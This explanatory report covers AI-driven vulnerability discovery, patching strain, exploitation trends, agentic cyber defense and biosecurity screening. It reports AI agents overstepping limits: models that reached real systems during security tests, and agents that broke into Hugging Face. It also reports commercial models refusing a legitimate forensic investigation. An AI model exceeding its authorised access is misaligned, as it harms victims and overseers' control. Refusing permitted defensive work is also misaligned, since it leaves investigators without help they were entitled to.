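Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, compared Anthropic's dashboard with its ledger, a public list of individual findings. VulnCheck sells information that helps companies decide which flaws to fix first, so it has a commercial interest in showing that most flaws can wait. But anyone can check his counts against the ledger.

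In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reported that 2,736 of 26,153 findings had reached the ledger. The ledger listed 202 as fixed, while the dashboard listed 421. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated for severity, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. In 18 cases, the maintainers had fixed the flaw before Anthropic reported it.

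The gap between the two counts of fixes had grown by November. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes Garrity's latest update, in which the ledger had 7,349 entries but only 217 fixes, compared with 629 fixes on the dashboard. Delayed publication may explain part of the gap, because Anthropic names a flaw's project only after its disclosure period has ended. Garrity suspects careless record-keeping. Maintainers had fixed about 4% or 12% of the flaws reported to them, depending on which count is right.

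The ledger also listed 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings, which led Garrity to question Anthropic's claim that 94% of the reviewed findings are real. Those counts don't necessarily contradict the claim, since Anthropic counts a duplicate as a real flaw. But a duplicate report gives the maintainer nothing new to fix.

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analyzed by early November, 19 were not security flaws, and he had confirmed six as low-severity flaws. He had to read them all to find the useful ones. Curl is only one project, and a well-examined one, so other maintainers may find their reports more useful.

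### More than 100,000 published flaws

Glasswing accounts for only a small part of the software flaws found in 2026. Most publicly known flaws get a number in a shared catalog called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). In February, FIRST, an international association of security teams, forecast a median of about 59,000 new entries for the year, according to Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026). The count passed 100,000 on November 13. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives VulnCheck's total as 100,222 and that of another tracker, CVE.ICU, as 97,664 the next morning. CVE.ICU had counted 48,150 in all of 2025.

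Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, but nobody has measured AI's share well. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with 442 entries, about 0.5% of the year's total, and the rest come from many companies and researchers. Some of the growth comes from better record-keeping, as two organizations that publish entries had expanded their work and added older flaws, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026).

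The same article describes human labor as the limit, with dips in the number of published flaws often happening because people are on vacation or sick. The US government's standards institute, NIST, can no longer analyze every entry in its own database. In April it gave priority to flaws that attackers already use and to software that the government or other critical users depend on. NDTV (2026) reports that NIST set aside about 29,000 older entries.

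Large developers released far more fixes in 2026 than in 2025. Google fixed 3,686 flaws in Chrome for computers between January and October, compared with 270 in all of 2025. Oracle's fixes rose from 1,379 to 3,561. Microsoft released more than 1,400 in October and nearly 1,100 in November, up from an average of about 100 a month in 2025, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026).

Microsoft puts most of a month's fixes into one round of updates, so ten times as many fixes don't take ten times as much work to install. FIRST therefore expected a steady load for organizations that run software and roughly double the work for those that maintain it. But updates are becoming more frequent. Oracle moved from quarterly to monthly security updates, and the developers of OpenSSH, which many administrators use to log in to remote computers, plan to release fixes more often instead of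 saving them up.

### Patches that broke things

In mid-November, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency within about a week, according to *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026). CNA (2026) reports that the causes remained unclear, but that security experts and US officials considered hurried patching a likely major factor. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said companies' patching was sometimes causing short-term disruption. Yuval Itzchakov, who runs technology at a security company, said emergency patches now go into core systems within hours, often without full testing, and change components that everything else relies on.

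None of this proves that patches caused the November outages, but a patch clearly did cause failures in April. A Microsoft security update failed to install on many servers and sent others into a loop of restarts. Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) explains that the loops could affect domain controllers, the machines that check who may log in to a company's network. Microsoft had to issue fixes for the update.

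Patches are sometimes slow because they need checking, and releasing them faster can mean checking them less. Canonical, which develops the Ubuntu operating system, now lets paying customers install patches written by AI agents before its engineers have finished reviewing them. Bank of America instead hired 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos Preview had found, which a school district couldn't afford to do.

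### Whether attacks rose

Until late summer, the best evidence showed no surge in attacks, but the totals now look different. In July, Business Standard found no rise in exploited flaws on the list kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). In August, Garrity said much the same about VulnCheck's data on the podcast Open Source Security (2026).

| Who counts, and what | All of 2025 | 2026 so far | Full year at the same pace |
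|---|---|---|---|
| CISA: flaws it confirms that hackers have used | 245 | 283 by early November | about 335 |
| Google: flaws disclosed and exploited in the period | 127 | 141 by the end of August | about 210 |
| VulnCheck: flaws with a first sign of exploitation | 884 | 1,363 by mid-November | about 1,570 |

The CISA figures come from NDTV, Google's from Greig (2026), in *Google*, and VulnCheck's 2025 count from Garrity (2026), in *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 2026*. VulnCheck's list is much longer than CISA's because it draws on many more sources. Some articles put CISA's 2026 figure at about 200, but that counts only flaws published this year, and attackers often use older ones.

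VulnCheck's count of 1,363 may also cover only flaws published in 2026, as CNA describes it, rather than everything VulnCheck added to its list this year, as Clubic (2026) describes it. The table uses Clubic's description. If CNA's is right, the increase from 2025 is much larger, because only 47.7% of the 884 flaws in the 2025 count had 2025 numbers (VulnCheck, 2026).

The number of flaws that attackers exploit grew rapidly in 2026. VulnCheck had counted 495 newly exploited flaws by the end of June, about 80 a month, and it added another 868 by mid-November, nearly 200 a month. People who want to calm fears often point out that attackers use only a small, stable share of published flaws. That share held at about 1.4% during 2026, after falling from about 1.8% in 2025, but the number of exploited flaws still rose because the number of published flaws was growing rapidly.

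Some of this increase could come from better detection. Zero Day Clock, a website that combines several lists of exploited flaws, warns against dividing the number of exploited flaws by the number published. More organizations can now publish CVE entries, which raises the number of published flaws but not the number exploited. The site also notes that such lists record when someone noticed an attack, which may be long after it began.

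It is also unclear whether AI caused the increase. Rapid7 (2026), another security vendor, found that confirmed attacks on newly published serious flaws rose from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025, before Mythos Preview existed. Google does think hackers are getting better at using AI to study patches. Most of the rise it saw in 2026 came from attackers quickly exploiting flaws that were already public, rather than newly discovered ones.

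The number of exploited flaws also doesn't measure the damage attackers did. In France, saboteurs disabled the refrigerators of about 700 supermarkets, and the French government blamed a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Investigators found that the compromised equipment included a Dixell controller. An attack like this may add only one or two flaws to the list, even though a flaw used once to steal a password also adds one.

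### How quickly attackers strike

Published estimates of how long attackers take to exploit a flaw range from hours to months. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) puts the median at 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 days in 2025. Alexander Leslie of the security company Recorded Future told Business Standard that the average had fallen from 72 hours to 24. VulnCheck includes flaws that were years old when attackers first used them, and even a few of those would push an average far above 24 hours. Leslie's figure must therefore cover a much narrower group, probably flaws that attackers exploited as soon as they could.

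VulnCheck's own data show why its median fell.

| First sign of exploitation, counted from publication | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the same day | 29% | 23% |
| After 1 to 31 days | 9% | 15% |
| After 32 to 365 days | 26% | 32% |
| After more than a year | 36% | 30% |

The share of these flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication barely changed, from about 38% in 2025 to about 39% in early 2026. The median fell mainly because fewer of the flaws were more than a year old. Among the fast attacks, fewer came by the day of publication and more came in the month after. We would expect this shift if attackers were learning more from patches and public descriptions, but half a year of data can't establish that they were.

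The top row of the table doesn't match the usual definition of a zero day either. Google Threat Intelligence Group counts a flaw as a zero day if attackers used it before a patch was public, whereas VulnCheck counts from the date the CVE entry was published. A developer may release the patch before that date or long after it.

How soon attackers exploit a flaw varies widely. A decoy machine that VulnCheck runs to attract hackers recorded an attempted attack on a Dixell controller 1 hour and 40 minutes after the controller's flaws appeared in the US database. An AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's software, and one group of attackers was using it within four days of its publication and five more groups within a week. A suspected Chinese espionage group exploited a flaw in VMware's vCenter for more than two months before a patch was available.

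### Comparing attacks with patch lag

The table gives a rough idea of how much faster patching helps. Suppose an organization uses all the software on VulnCheck's list, and each patch comes out on the day the flaw is published. In the first half of 2026, installing every patch within a day would have protected the organization before the first known attack for about 77% of the flaws. Waiting a month would have lowered that share to 61%. In 2025, the same delay would have lowered it by 9 percentage points instead of 15.

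Most organizations aren't hit by the first attack on a flaw, so a late patch often still protects them. They also don't have to patch everything quickly, because attackers use few of the flaws. In June CISA dropped fixed deadlines and told organizations to start with flaws that attackers already use and machines exposed to the internet. The most urgent cases can have a three-day deadline, which CISA gave federal agencies in November when attackers began exploiting an OpenSSH flaw.

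For many devices, a patch never arrives. Copeland, which sells the Dixell controllers, stopped issuing patches for them in March. About 41% of web traffic from Windows computers in India in September came from Windows 10, which now gets security fixes only if the owner signs up for extended updates, which cost nearly 6,000 rupees for the first year. About one in five Android phones in India runs a version too old for Google's critical system fixes. Better AI can find more flaws in this equipment, but the owners will mostly have to replace it or disconnect it from the internet.

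### What each view can claim

People who expect AI to defend against AI can point to Mozilla, Google and the companies that repaired thousands of flaws in their own code. They can also say that publishing the flaws AI finds has not helped attackers so far. VulnCheck found that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws credited to AI (1.3%), about the same share as for other flaws. The benefits may be larger than the statistics show, because they don't count attacks that were prevented when developers fixed flaws before attackers found them.

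There is also an early hint that the supply of flaws is limited, as the flaw-count model assumes. Hendrix and Faler note that Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the Linux operating system, sees signs that the surge in patches prompted by AI has peaked. That could mean that Linux developers are running out of flaws that current models can find, or that people have stopped looking so hard. A better model might cause another surge.

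People who expect attackers to keep the advantage can point to the slow steps after discovery and to the number of exploited flaws, which rose in all three counts. The OpenSSH developers are also worried because they have repeatedly seen AI tools find a flaw that another researcher then found independently. Such overlap is dangerous for an open-source project with hundreds of reports waiting.

The evidence from 2026 gives less support to the view that defensive needs rule out a treaty. Many open-source maintainers already have more reports than they can handle, so they would lose little for some time if AI stopped improving. Mozilla would lose more. It found over ten times as many flaws in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla's engineers had also built better search tools, which may explain part of the increase. But if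 even half of it came from the model, a developer limited to the older model would have missed many flaws that a rival with the newer one could find.

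## Which defenders can use AI, and how freely

Mozilla could fix hundreds of flaws in one release because it employs engineers who know its code. Most organizations have no such engineers, and a better model alone does little for them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) calls the weakest of them "trailing-edge organizations," which run old software, have few security staff and install patches late. The paper cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

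Old software can be hard to replace even when someone wants to. *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees* (Ellis, 2026) describes an airport computer that still runs Windows XP because a program on it depends on something older than the iPhone.

### Protected by a shortage of attackers

Many of these organizations have still escaped serious attacks. Murphy and Stone think this is because vulnerable companies far outnumber the people able to attack them. A break-in needs a skilled person at several steps, from choosing the target to finding a way through an unfamiliar network. People with those skills can often earn a good living legally, and those who turn to crime risk arrest. A small company could therefore neglect its security and reasonably expect that nobody would attack it.

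AI could end this protection by making attacks cheaper. To use invented numbers, suppose a criminal has a 20% chance of extracting a $20,000 ransom from a small company, so an attack brings in $4,000 on average. If the attack takes $10,000 worth of skilled work, the criminal has no financial reason to try. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000, the attack becomes profitable, even though the company's security is no worse than before.

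Murphy and Stone also object to applying Garfinkel and Dafoe's model to such companies. In that model, defenders eventually gain as both sides invest more, but a company that doesn't respond to new threats never reaches that stage. Murphy and Stone expect many companies to spend more only after an attack has hurt them. By then, matching today's best defenders may not be enough, because AI will also let attackers exploit flaws sooner.

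MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), by the researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, gives a much less alarming account. Attackers have automated break-ins for decades. In 2003 the SQL Slammer worm doubled the number of infected machines every 8.5 seconds. People still do most of the work after a ransomware gang gets into a network. MalwareTech thinks that an ordinary script could do much of it, and that gangs haven't bothered to write one because they already succeed often enough.

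Using AI to attack a network was also expensive. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had Claude Mythos Preview attack a simulated corporate network. The model completed 22 of the 32 steps on average and took over the whole network in three of ten attempts. MalwareTech estimates that each attempt cost $2,500 to $12,500, or roughly $8,000 to $42,000 per success, and says a criminal could hire several people for that.

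MalwareTech finds the failures reassuring because the simulated network was deliberately vulnerable and had no active defenders. But a trailing-edge organization may look a lot like that network, and a 30% chance of losing everything would be a serious risk for it. In the example above, an attack would be profitable even at the lowest price in the range. Hiring people also doesn't answer Murphy and Stone if there aren't enough skilled people to hire.

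MalwareTech wrote in September 2026 that few attackers used AI. That had begun to change by late November, when the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published advice on automated attack tools such as ARTEX. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* explains that these tools began as legitimate programs for testing security, but criminals now run them cheaply, often with open-weight models. They mostly look for leaked or default passwords and badly configured systems. The security company Infrawatch found such tools on 8,105 machines. Some may belong to legitimate testers, and the count doesn't show how many attacks succeeded, but Murphy and Stone predicted this kind of cheap attack on weak targets.

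### Why a person has to approve the defense

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers can. His NCSC piece, *One does not simply defend agentically*, opens with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political.

An attacker's AI can try thousands of variations of an exploit and keep the one that works, because each attempt clearly succeeds or fails. A defender's AI often can't tell whether its changes helped. If no breach follows a change to the firewall, the change may have stopped an attack, or there may have been no attacker.

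Mistakes harm defenders more than attackers, as Lohn also argued, because a defensive action affects a system that people are using. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, gives Chismon's examples of a patch that disables remote access and a firewall rule that stops part of a business from working. Either could cause the kind of outage the defender wanted to prevent. Chismon therefore thinks a person has to assess each such action and be accountable for it. He wrote that some company directors would see little difference between an outage caused by an attacker and one caused by their own staff, except that they can reprimand their staff.

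He proposes judging an automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Suppose a hospital's AI notices at night that an office computer is sending data to an unfamiliar address. It could block that computer from connecting to the address, or change the firewall to block all remote connections to the hospital.

| Test | Block one address for one office computer | Block all remote connections |
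|---|---|---|
| Reach | One computer | Every department and outside supplier |
| Impact | The computer can't contact one address | Staff at home and the engineers who maintain the scanners lose access |
| Criticality | The office work can wait until morning | Doctors may need a specialist elsewhere to read an urgent scan |
| Predictability | Records show that the computer has never used the address before | Nobody has a full list of who relies on the connections |
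| Reversibility | An administrator can remove the rule in seconds | The rule may lock out the administrator who would remove it, and a delayed diagnosis may do lasting harm |

The hospital could reasonably let the AI make the smaller change by itself but have it call someone before making the larger one. The predictability test is probably the hardest, because old networks often have connections that nobody remembers. Chismon wants research on how to prove that supposedly low-risk actions are low-risk. According to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, he suggests that AI might analyze traffic records to show that an organization knows every route its clients use to connect, or examine a program to determine every network connection it could make.

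Waiting for approval gives attackers time to get further into a network. MalwareTech cites figures from the security company CrowdStrike showing that criminals in 2025 took 29 minutes on average to get from the first computer they broke into to another one, or to gain greater privileges on it. The fastest took 27 seconds. If an organization needs half an hour to approve a response, an average human attacker can do this before the response begins, even if an AI detects the break-in instantly.

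MalwareTech proposes that ordinary security software automatically disconnect a computer when it detects clear signs of password theft. This takes no generative AI, and staff can reconnect the computer if the alarm was false. Suppose disconnecting it costs $200 in lost work, and a successful attack would cost $1 million. If disconnecting it reliably stops the attack, doing so is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real attack is above 0.02%. Blocking all remote connections might cost $100,000, which would be worthwhile only if the chance were above 10%. An organization can therefore accept far more false alarms for small, reversible actions than for large ones.

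### Limits on the attacker's AI

In comments published by Global Security Mag, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs qualifies Chismon's argument. He says attackers can't simply give an AI broad access and leave it unsupervised either, because it might scan the wrong target, leave evidence or expose the person running it, who could then go to prison. An engineer whose AI breaks the company's remote access may be disciplined or sued, but is rarely arrested. Krell recommends that organizations approve certain low-risk, reversible actions in advance and test how to undo them.

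Agents sometimes stray from their targets. Martin notes that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic methods such as reusing exposed passwords. A criminal whose agent strayed like this could attract police attention.

But the threat of arrest is weaker for hackers who work for a government or live where the police don't pursue them. Murphy and Stone add that investigators have often identified attackers from human habits, such as how they design exploits or reuse malicious code. If AI writes the code, some of those clues may disappear.

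Krell and Chismon mostly agree on what defenders should do now, since both would start with the safest actions. They differ more on how large the defenders' remaining disadvantage is. Krell treats the defender's problem as one of approvals and procedures, which a well-run company can fix. That helps less when an organization has no one to write the procedures or test how to undo an action.

### The Cyber Shield

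The NCSC plans to give AI a larger role in defense through its Cyber Shield, which would use "red" agents to look for weaknesses and "blue" agents to defend against attacks as they happen. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* lists other planned functions, including scanning critical British networks for exposed flaws and automatically blocking known malicious websites nationwide. The agents would share information, but each organization would control its own.

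A central agency could do part of the defensive work for organizations that lag behind. A small water company, for example, wouldn't need its own AI expert to learn that one of its machines was open to the internet. Blocking a malicious website nationwide affects a great many people, but it may still be fairly safe if officials have checked the site carefully and can lift the block quickly.

Repairing weaknesses is harder to centralize than finding them. ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'* reports that the shield's agents would at first only find weaknesses and would later repair them automatically. In Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield*, security specialists warn that many of the organizations involved have old equipment and may struggle to pay for AI on this scale. Kevin Marriott of the training company Immersive asks whether anyone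 will act on a national scanner's findings or whether they will "disappear into the abyss." Open-source maintainers already have this problem with the flaws found by Project Glasswing.

There is some evidence that the UK government can fix vulnerabilities in its own systems. Two pilot programs helped find and patch more than 1,000 of them across government, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. We can't tell how much safer this made the government without knowing how many flaws the programs found in total, or how serious they were.

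AISI is more hopeful about AI in defense than Chismon is. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, AISI's short introduction to its joint work with the NCSC, describes three uses for AI: strengthening systems before an attack, detecting and investigating attacks, and responding to them automatically. AISI recommends that organizations prepare now so defenders can keep an advantage as AI improves.

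Chismon's objection applies mainly to automatic response. An AI that searches a program for flaws before release or summarizes records for a human analyst can't cause an outage, so defenders can use AI quite freely for much of their work. Caution hurts them most once an attacker is inside the network, when a delay of minutes can matter.

### Who gets the strongest models

A developer can try to offset defenders' disadvantages through differential access, which means giving them a capable model earlier, or with fewer restrictions, than everyone else. Who gets the model, and how much earlier, depends on the risk. If a model adds little to what attackers can already do, the developer can release it to everyone and help hospitals and utilities adopt it. For a riskier model, the developer might check applicants' identities, allow only the functions they need and monitor what they do. The most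 dangerous models might go only to a few organizations that can keep them secure.

Anthropic took a restrictive approach with Project Glasswing. It makes sense to start with companies that write widely used software or protect many clients, so a small company that protects only itself has a much lower priority.

A developer has to trust a defender before giving it access to a model. A school district with weak security might let an attacker steal its access, so the organizations that most need help are often the least likely to qualify. A developer or government could instead run the model for them, for example by testing a hospital's network and giving the hospital a list of weaknesses. The hospital would still have to fix those weaknesses.

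AI safeguards can block expert defenders too. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, the company wanted to use AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 of the agents' actions. SC Media's *Why human-speed defense has failed*, a commentary on the attack, says the first commercial models Hugging Face tried blocked the work because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator submitting malicious code from the attacker who had used it. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and rebuilt the timeline in hours.

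In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) describes how model restrictions harm security teams responding to attacks. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly argued that a model can't judge a request without knowing its context. A trusted-access program can supply some of that context by checking who the user is. But it would have to approve investigators before an attack, since they may have only minutes to spare during one.

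Access to the newest models can also depend on foreign governments. TechRadar reports that in September President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with British testers until American labs had done their own testing. The UK's AI minister said his government had since worked with the White House to keep AISI's access. The dispute was about testing, but a country that relies on another country's AI for defense could face the same problem.

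### How long the head start lasts

Open-weight models limit how long differential access can help, because a developer can't control who uses them. In July 2026 AISI estimated that two leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best models on cyber tasks.

Suppose a defender finds a flaw on the day it gets access to a new model, and the software's maintainer takes the full 90-day disclosure period to release a patch. Users then have one to four months to install the patch before an open-weight model of similar ability appears. If the defender finds the flaw two months later, the open-weight model may appear before the patch does. Many of the flaws reported through Glasswing took longer than 90 days to patch.

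The head start may also be shorter than the lag between models. Infosecurity Magazine reports that criminals get AI from illegal resellers as well as from open-weight models, and a spy agency might steal a model. But an open-weight model that scores well on tests doesn't immediately give every criminal a working attack tool. AISI's estimate covers only two models, and the next one could take less or more time to arrive.

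A head start of a few months helps a software company that can update its users' machines automatically much more than it helps a business that takes a year to install a patch. Differential access therefore tends to widen the security gap between well-run and badly run organizations, even if it makes both safer.

### Whether defense needs the newest model

Being left out of these programs matters less if older models are good enough. Older models can find real flaws. Murphy and Stone mention that in 2024 Google used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that human reviewers had missed, and fixed it before release. The companies that patched their own code with Claude Opus 4.7 were also using a less capable model than Mythos Preview. In Hugging Face's investigation, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was good enough, and it was more useful than stronger models that refused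 to help.

But Mozilla's experience with Mythos Preview suggests that newer models find more vulnerabilities, so software makers could miss many if an access program or a treaty kept them on an older model.

For most organizations, how well AI can protect them depends on who is attacking. A criminal with an open-weight model will probably find many of the same weaknesses as a defender who runs that model first. Lohn thought this overlap would help defenders. A spy agency with a better, secret model could find flaws that the defender's model can't. Few small companies have to worry about that, but operating system makers and power grid operators do.

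Most break-ins don't begin with a flaw that only the best model could find. According to the NCSC's annual report for the year to August 2026, 88% of incidents at large organizations began in one of four ways: attacks on public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, and attacks on remote services. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* quotes security specialists who complain that default passwords and exposed systems are still common. Some attacks on public-facing applications use new flaws, so the 88% doesn't measure how many attacks older models could prevent.

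Some of the best protections need no AI. When a technician logs in to an employee's computer remotely, Windows may keep a scrambled version of the technician's password in memory. An intruder on that computer can copy it and use it to log in elsewhere without learning the password. MalwareTech recommends a Windows feature called Credential Guard, which keeps these secrets in a protected area where the intruder can't read them. Another feature gives every computer its own administrator password, so that stealing one doesn't open the rest. These defenses work against a fast AI as well as a slow human, because neither can get anything from the computer that helps it log in to others.

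Someone still has to turn the features on and check that old programs keep working. An AI assistant could guide a small organization through this, and an ordinary commercial model would probably be enough. But the organization would still need someone with the time and authority to make the changes, and trailing-edge organizations often lack such a person.

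## Defense against engineered pathogens

A browser developer can send a fix to hundreds of millions of computers overnight, and each extra copy costs almost nothing. A vaccine takes longer because a factory has to make each dose, someone has to deliver and inject it, and the body then needs a week or more to build up protection. Doctors also can't take back an injection the way a software company can replace a bad update, so regulators want tests on volunteers first. Faster computers don't shorten the time it takes to watch for side effects. Researchers in Uganda who announced a trial of a new Ebola vaccine in November 2026 plan to monitor about 224 volunteers for about a year, according to allAfrica's *Uganda Launches Africa's First MMA Ebola Vaccine Trial Amid Outbreak* (2026).

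Meanwhile the pathogen keeps spreading, whether it is engineered or natural, so natural outbreaks provide much of the evidence on how well the defenses work.

### What each day of delay costs

If cases double every T days, they grow by a factor of 2^(t/T) in t days. Suppose they double every 5 days and a vaccine takes 100 days. The vaccine arrives after 20 doublings, when one early case has become about a million if nothing slows the spread. Detecting the outbreak 15 days earlier means three fewer doublings before the vaccine arrives, and so an eighth as many cases. Real outbreaks rarely grow this fast for 100 days, because people start to avoid one another and fewer are left to infect. Many also spread more slowly from the start.

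| Doubling time | Growth in cases over 100 days | Reduction from detecting the outbreak 15 days earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | about 1,000,000-fold | 8-fold |
| 10 days | about 1,000-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 20 days | 32-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 33 days | about 8-fold | 1.4-fold |

If cases double every T days and a vaccine arrives after t days, their growth by then depends only on the ratio of t to T. Lengthening the doubling time from 5 days to 10 therefore helps as much as getting a vaccine in 50 days instead of 100, since either reduces the number of doublings from 20 to 10. Doing both reduces it to five, so cases grow 32-fold instead of about a million-fold.

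The last row is close to what happened in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) in mid-2026, during an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, one of several viruses that cause Ebola. The World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 2,124 infections by July 17, according to Technology Networks' *Existing Vaccine May Help Counter Ebola Outbreak* (2026). CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling for Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives more than 7,200 by September 13, so the count was doubling every 33 days. By November 30 it had passed 12,100, with nearly 6,000 deaths, according to allAfrica's *First Vaccine Designed for Bundibugyo Ebolavirus Begins Efficacy Testing in DRC* (2026).

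New confirmed cases fell from about 88 a day in the first of these periods to about 63 a day in the second, although there was no proven vaccine. Isolating patients and tracing their contacts probably helped. But AP's *First vaccine designed to protect against a rare virus that causes Ebola* (2026) reports that health workers were still finding cases among people nobody had been monitoring, so some of the slowdown may reflect infections they missed.

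### Screening DNA orders

Defenders would avoid this race if they could stop an attacker from making the pathogen. Laboratories often buy DNA from companies that make it to order. Many of these companies use software to check each order for sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and they investigate the customer if they find one.

AI can weaken this check. A protein's function depends largely on its shape, and quite different sequences can produce similar shapes. Software that recognizes a toxin by its usual sequence may miss a redesigned version.

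*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) measured how serious this weakness was. The team, which included Microsoft researchers, used open-source AI tools to redesign known proteins of concern, then ran the new sequences through the screening software that DNA companies use. The software couldn't reliably detect the redesigned variants, which numbered more than 75,000 according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*.

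The researchers then worked with four DNA synthesis companies to develop patches, according to *The Paraphrase Project*. In a second test, the patched software caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, GlobalSpec reports.

Screening is the part of biodefense that most resembles cybersecurity. Defenders found the weakness with the same kind of tool an attacker might use, and they fixed it by updating software, without having to treat any patients. The 97% figure is hard to interpret because the variants were computer predictions, and nobody knows how many of the missed sequences would produce a working protein. Turning a DNA fragment that gets past the software into a pathogen that can spread would also take much more work.

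An outside expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thought the bigger challenge would be predicting which entirely new proteins could be dangerous. A database can't list a toxin that nobody has made yet. AI that predicts what a protein does, instead of checking what it resembles, might help, but it would also flag some harmless research. Better software also won't help at a company that doesn't screen its orders.

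Some researchers would also restrict the data that biological AI systems learn from. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a proposal from the research organization RAND to give only legitimate scientists access to the data with the most potential for misuse. Drug companies already keep much of their data private, so the proposal matters most for what universities and research institutes publish. It could slow work on cures. It would also have to cover many systems, since the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) cites a count of more than 1,100 biological AI systems in 76 countries. Nearly one in four of the leading tools raised immediate concerns about misuse.

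### Finding an outbreak sooner

Doctors may not notice a new viral disease until many people have it, especially if the first symptoms look like flu. By then, infected people have often already shed genetic material from the virus into the sewage. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many cities tested sewage for that one virus. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads a sample of all the genetic material in the sewage, so it can in principle reveal a virus nobody was looking for. EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*, a secondary overview, names the Nucleic Acid Observatory as a pioneer of this approach.

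Most of what the sequencing machine reads comes from harmless bacteria, food and people. AI can help sort it by flagging fragments that resemble parts of known viruses, or sequences that become more common every week. The Secretariat also describes AI tools that combine several kinds of health data for early warning, and a tool called VISTA that identifies animal viruses likely to infect other species. But it warns that models trained on incomplete data can fail against new threats, which would include an engineered virus.

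Large increases in sequencing add relatively little warning of an outbreak. If the viral material in sewage rises in proportion to the number of infected people, a system must be eight times as sensitive to detect an outbreak at an eighth of the size, which might require eight times as much sequencing. For an outbreak that doubles every 5 days, this gains 15 days. A laboratory that takes 10 days to collect, sequence and analyze its samples could gain 5 days at lower cost by working twice as fast, and AI is perhaps most useful for this.

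People also have to act on an alarm quickly. In the West African Ebola epidemic that began in 2014, 138 days passed between the first reports to WHO and the declaration of an international emergency. In 2026, the same step took 12 days. In an outbreak that doubled every 5 days, saving those 126 days would help far more than any plausible improvement in sequencing. No one has yet shown that wastewater sequencing can catch an unknown pandemic virus in time.

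### A vaccine in 100 days

Since the COVID-19 pandemic, governments and health organizations have pursued the 100 Days Mission, a goal of making tests, treatments and vaccines available within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. Modelers estimate that COVID-19 vaccines could have saved more than 8 million additional lives if they had arrived that fast, according to allAfrica's *CEPI Launches Global Plan to Secure the Future Against Epidemic and Pandemic*. In January 2026 the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, which tracks progress toward the goal, judged it "not yet achievable in many areas."

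AI can speed up the choice of what to put in a vaccine. Programs that predict protein structures have mapped surface proteins across the virus family that includes dengue and Zika, and revealed previously unknown ways these viruses enter cells. In a test on ten past flu seasons, VaxSeer, an AI system from MIT, chose better vaccine strains than the WHO did in nine. But scientists have tracked flu for decades, so the result may not carry over to a new virus.

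AI can also design antibodies, which are proteins that attach to a virus and can block it. An injected antibody starts to work right away, whereas after a vaccine the body has to make its own. But researchers still have to show that each design is safe and works in people.

The Secretariat thinks this work is most valuable between outbreaks. Scientists could use AI to build libraries of prototype vaccines for the most worrying virus families, then adapt the closest vaccine when a new virus appears. This would help most against a pathogen that resembles one the library already covers.

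The Bundibugyo outbreak showed how far the rest of the process lags behind design. In *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough*, Lurie and Kelland (2026) describe the response of their organization, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development. The Serum Institute of India took only 14 days to make enough active ingredient for the first trials of a vaccine designed at Oxford University. Volunteers received the first experimental doses 80 days after the first reported case, less than half the time it took in the West African epidemic. Lurie and Kelland credit investments CEPI and its partners made before the outbreak.

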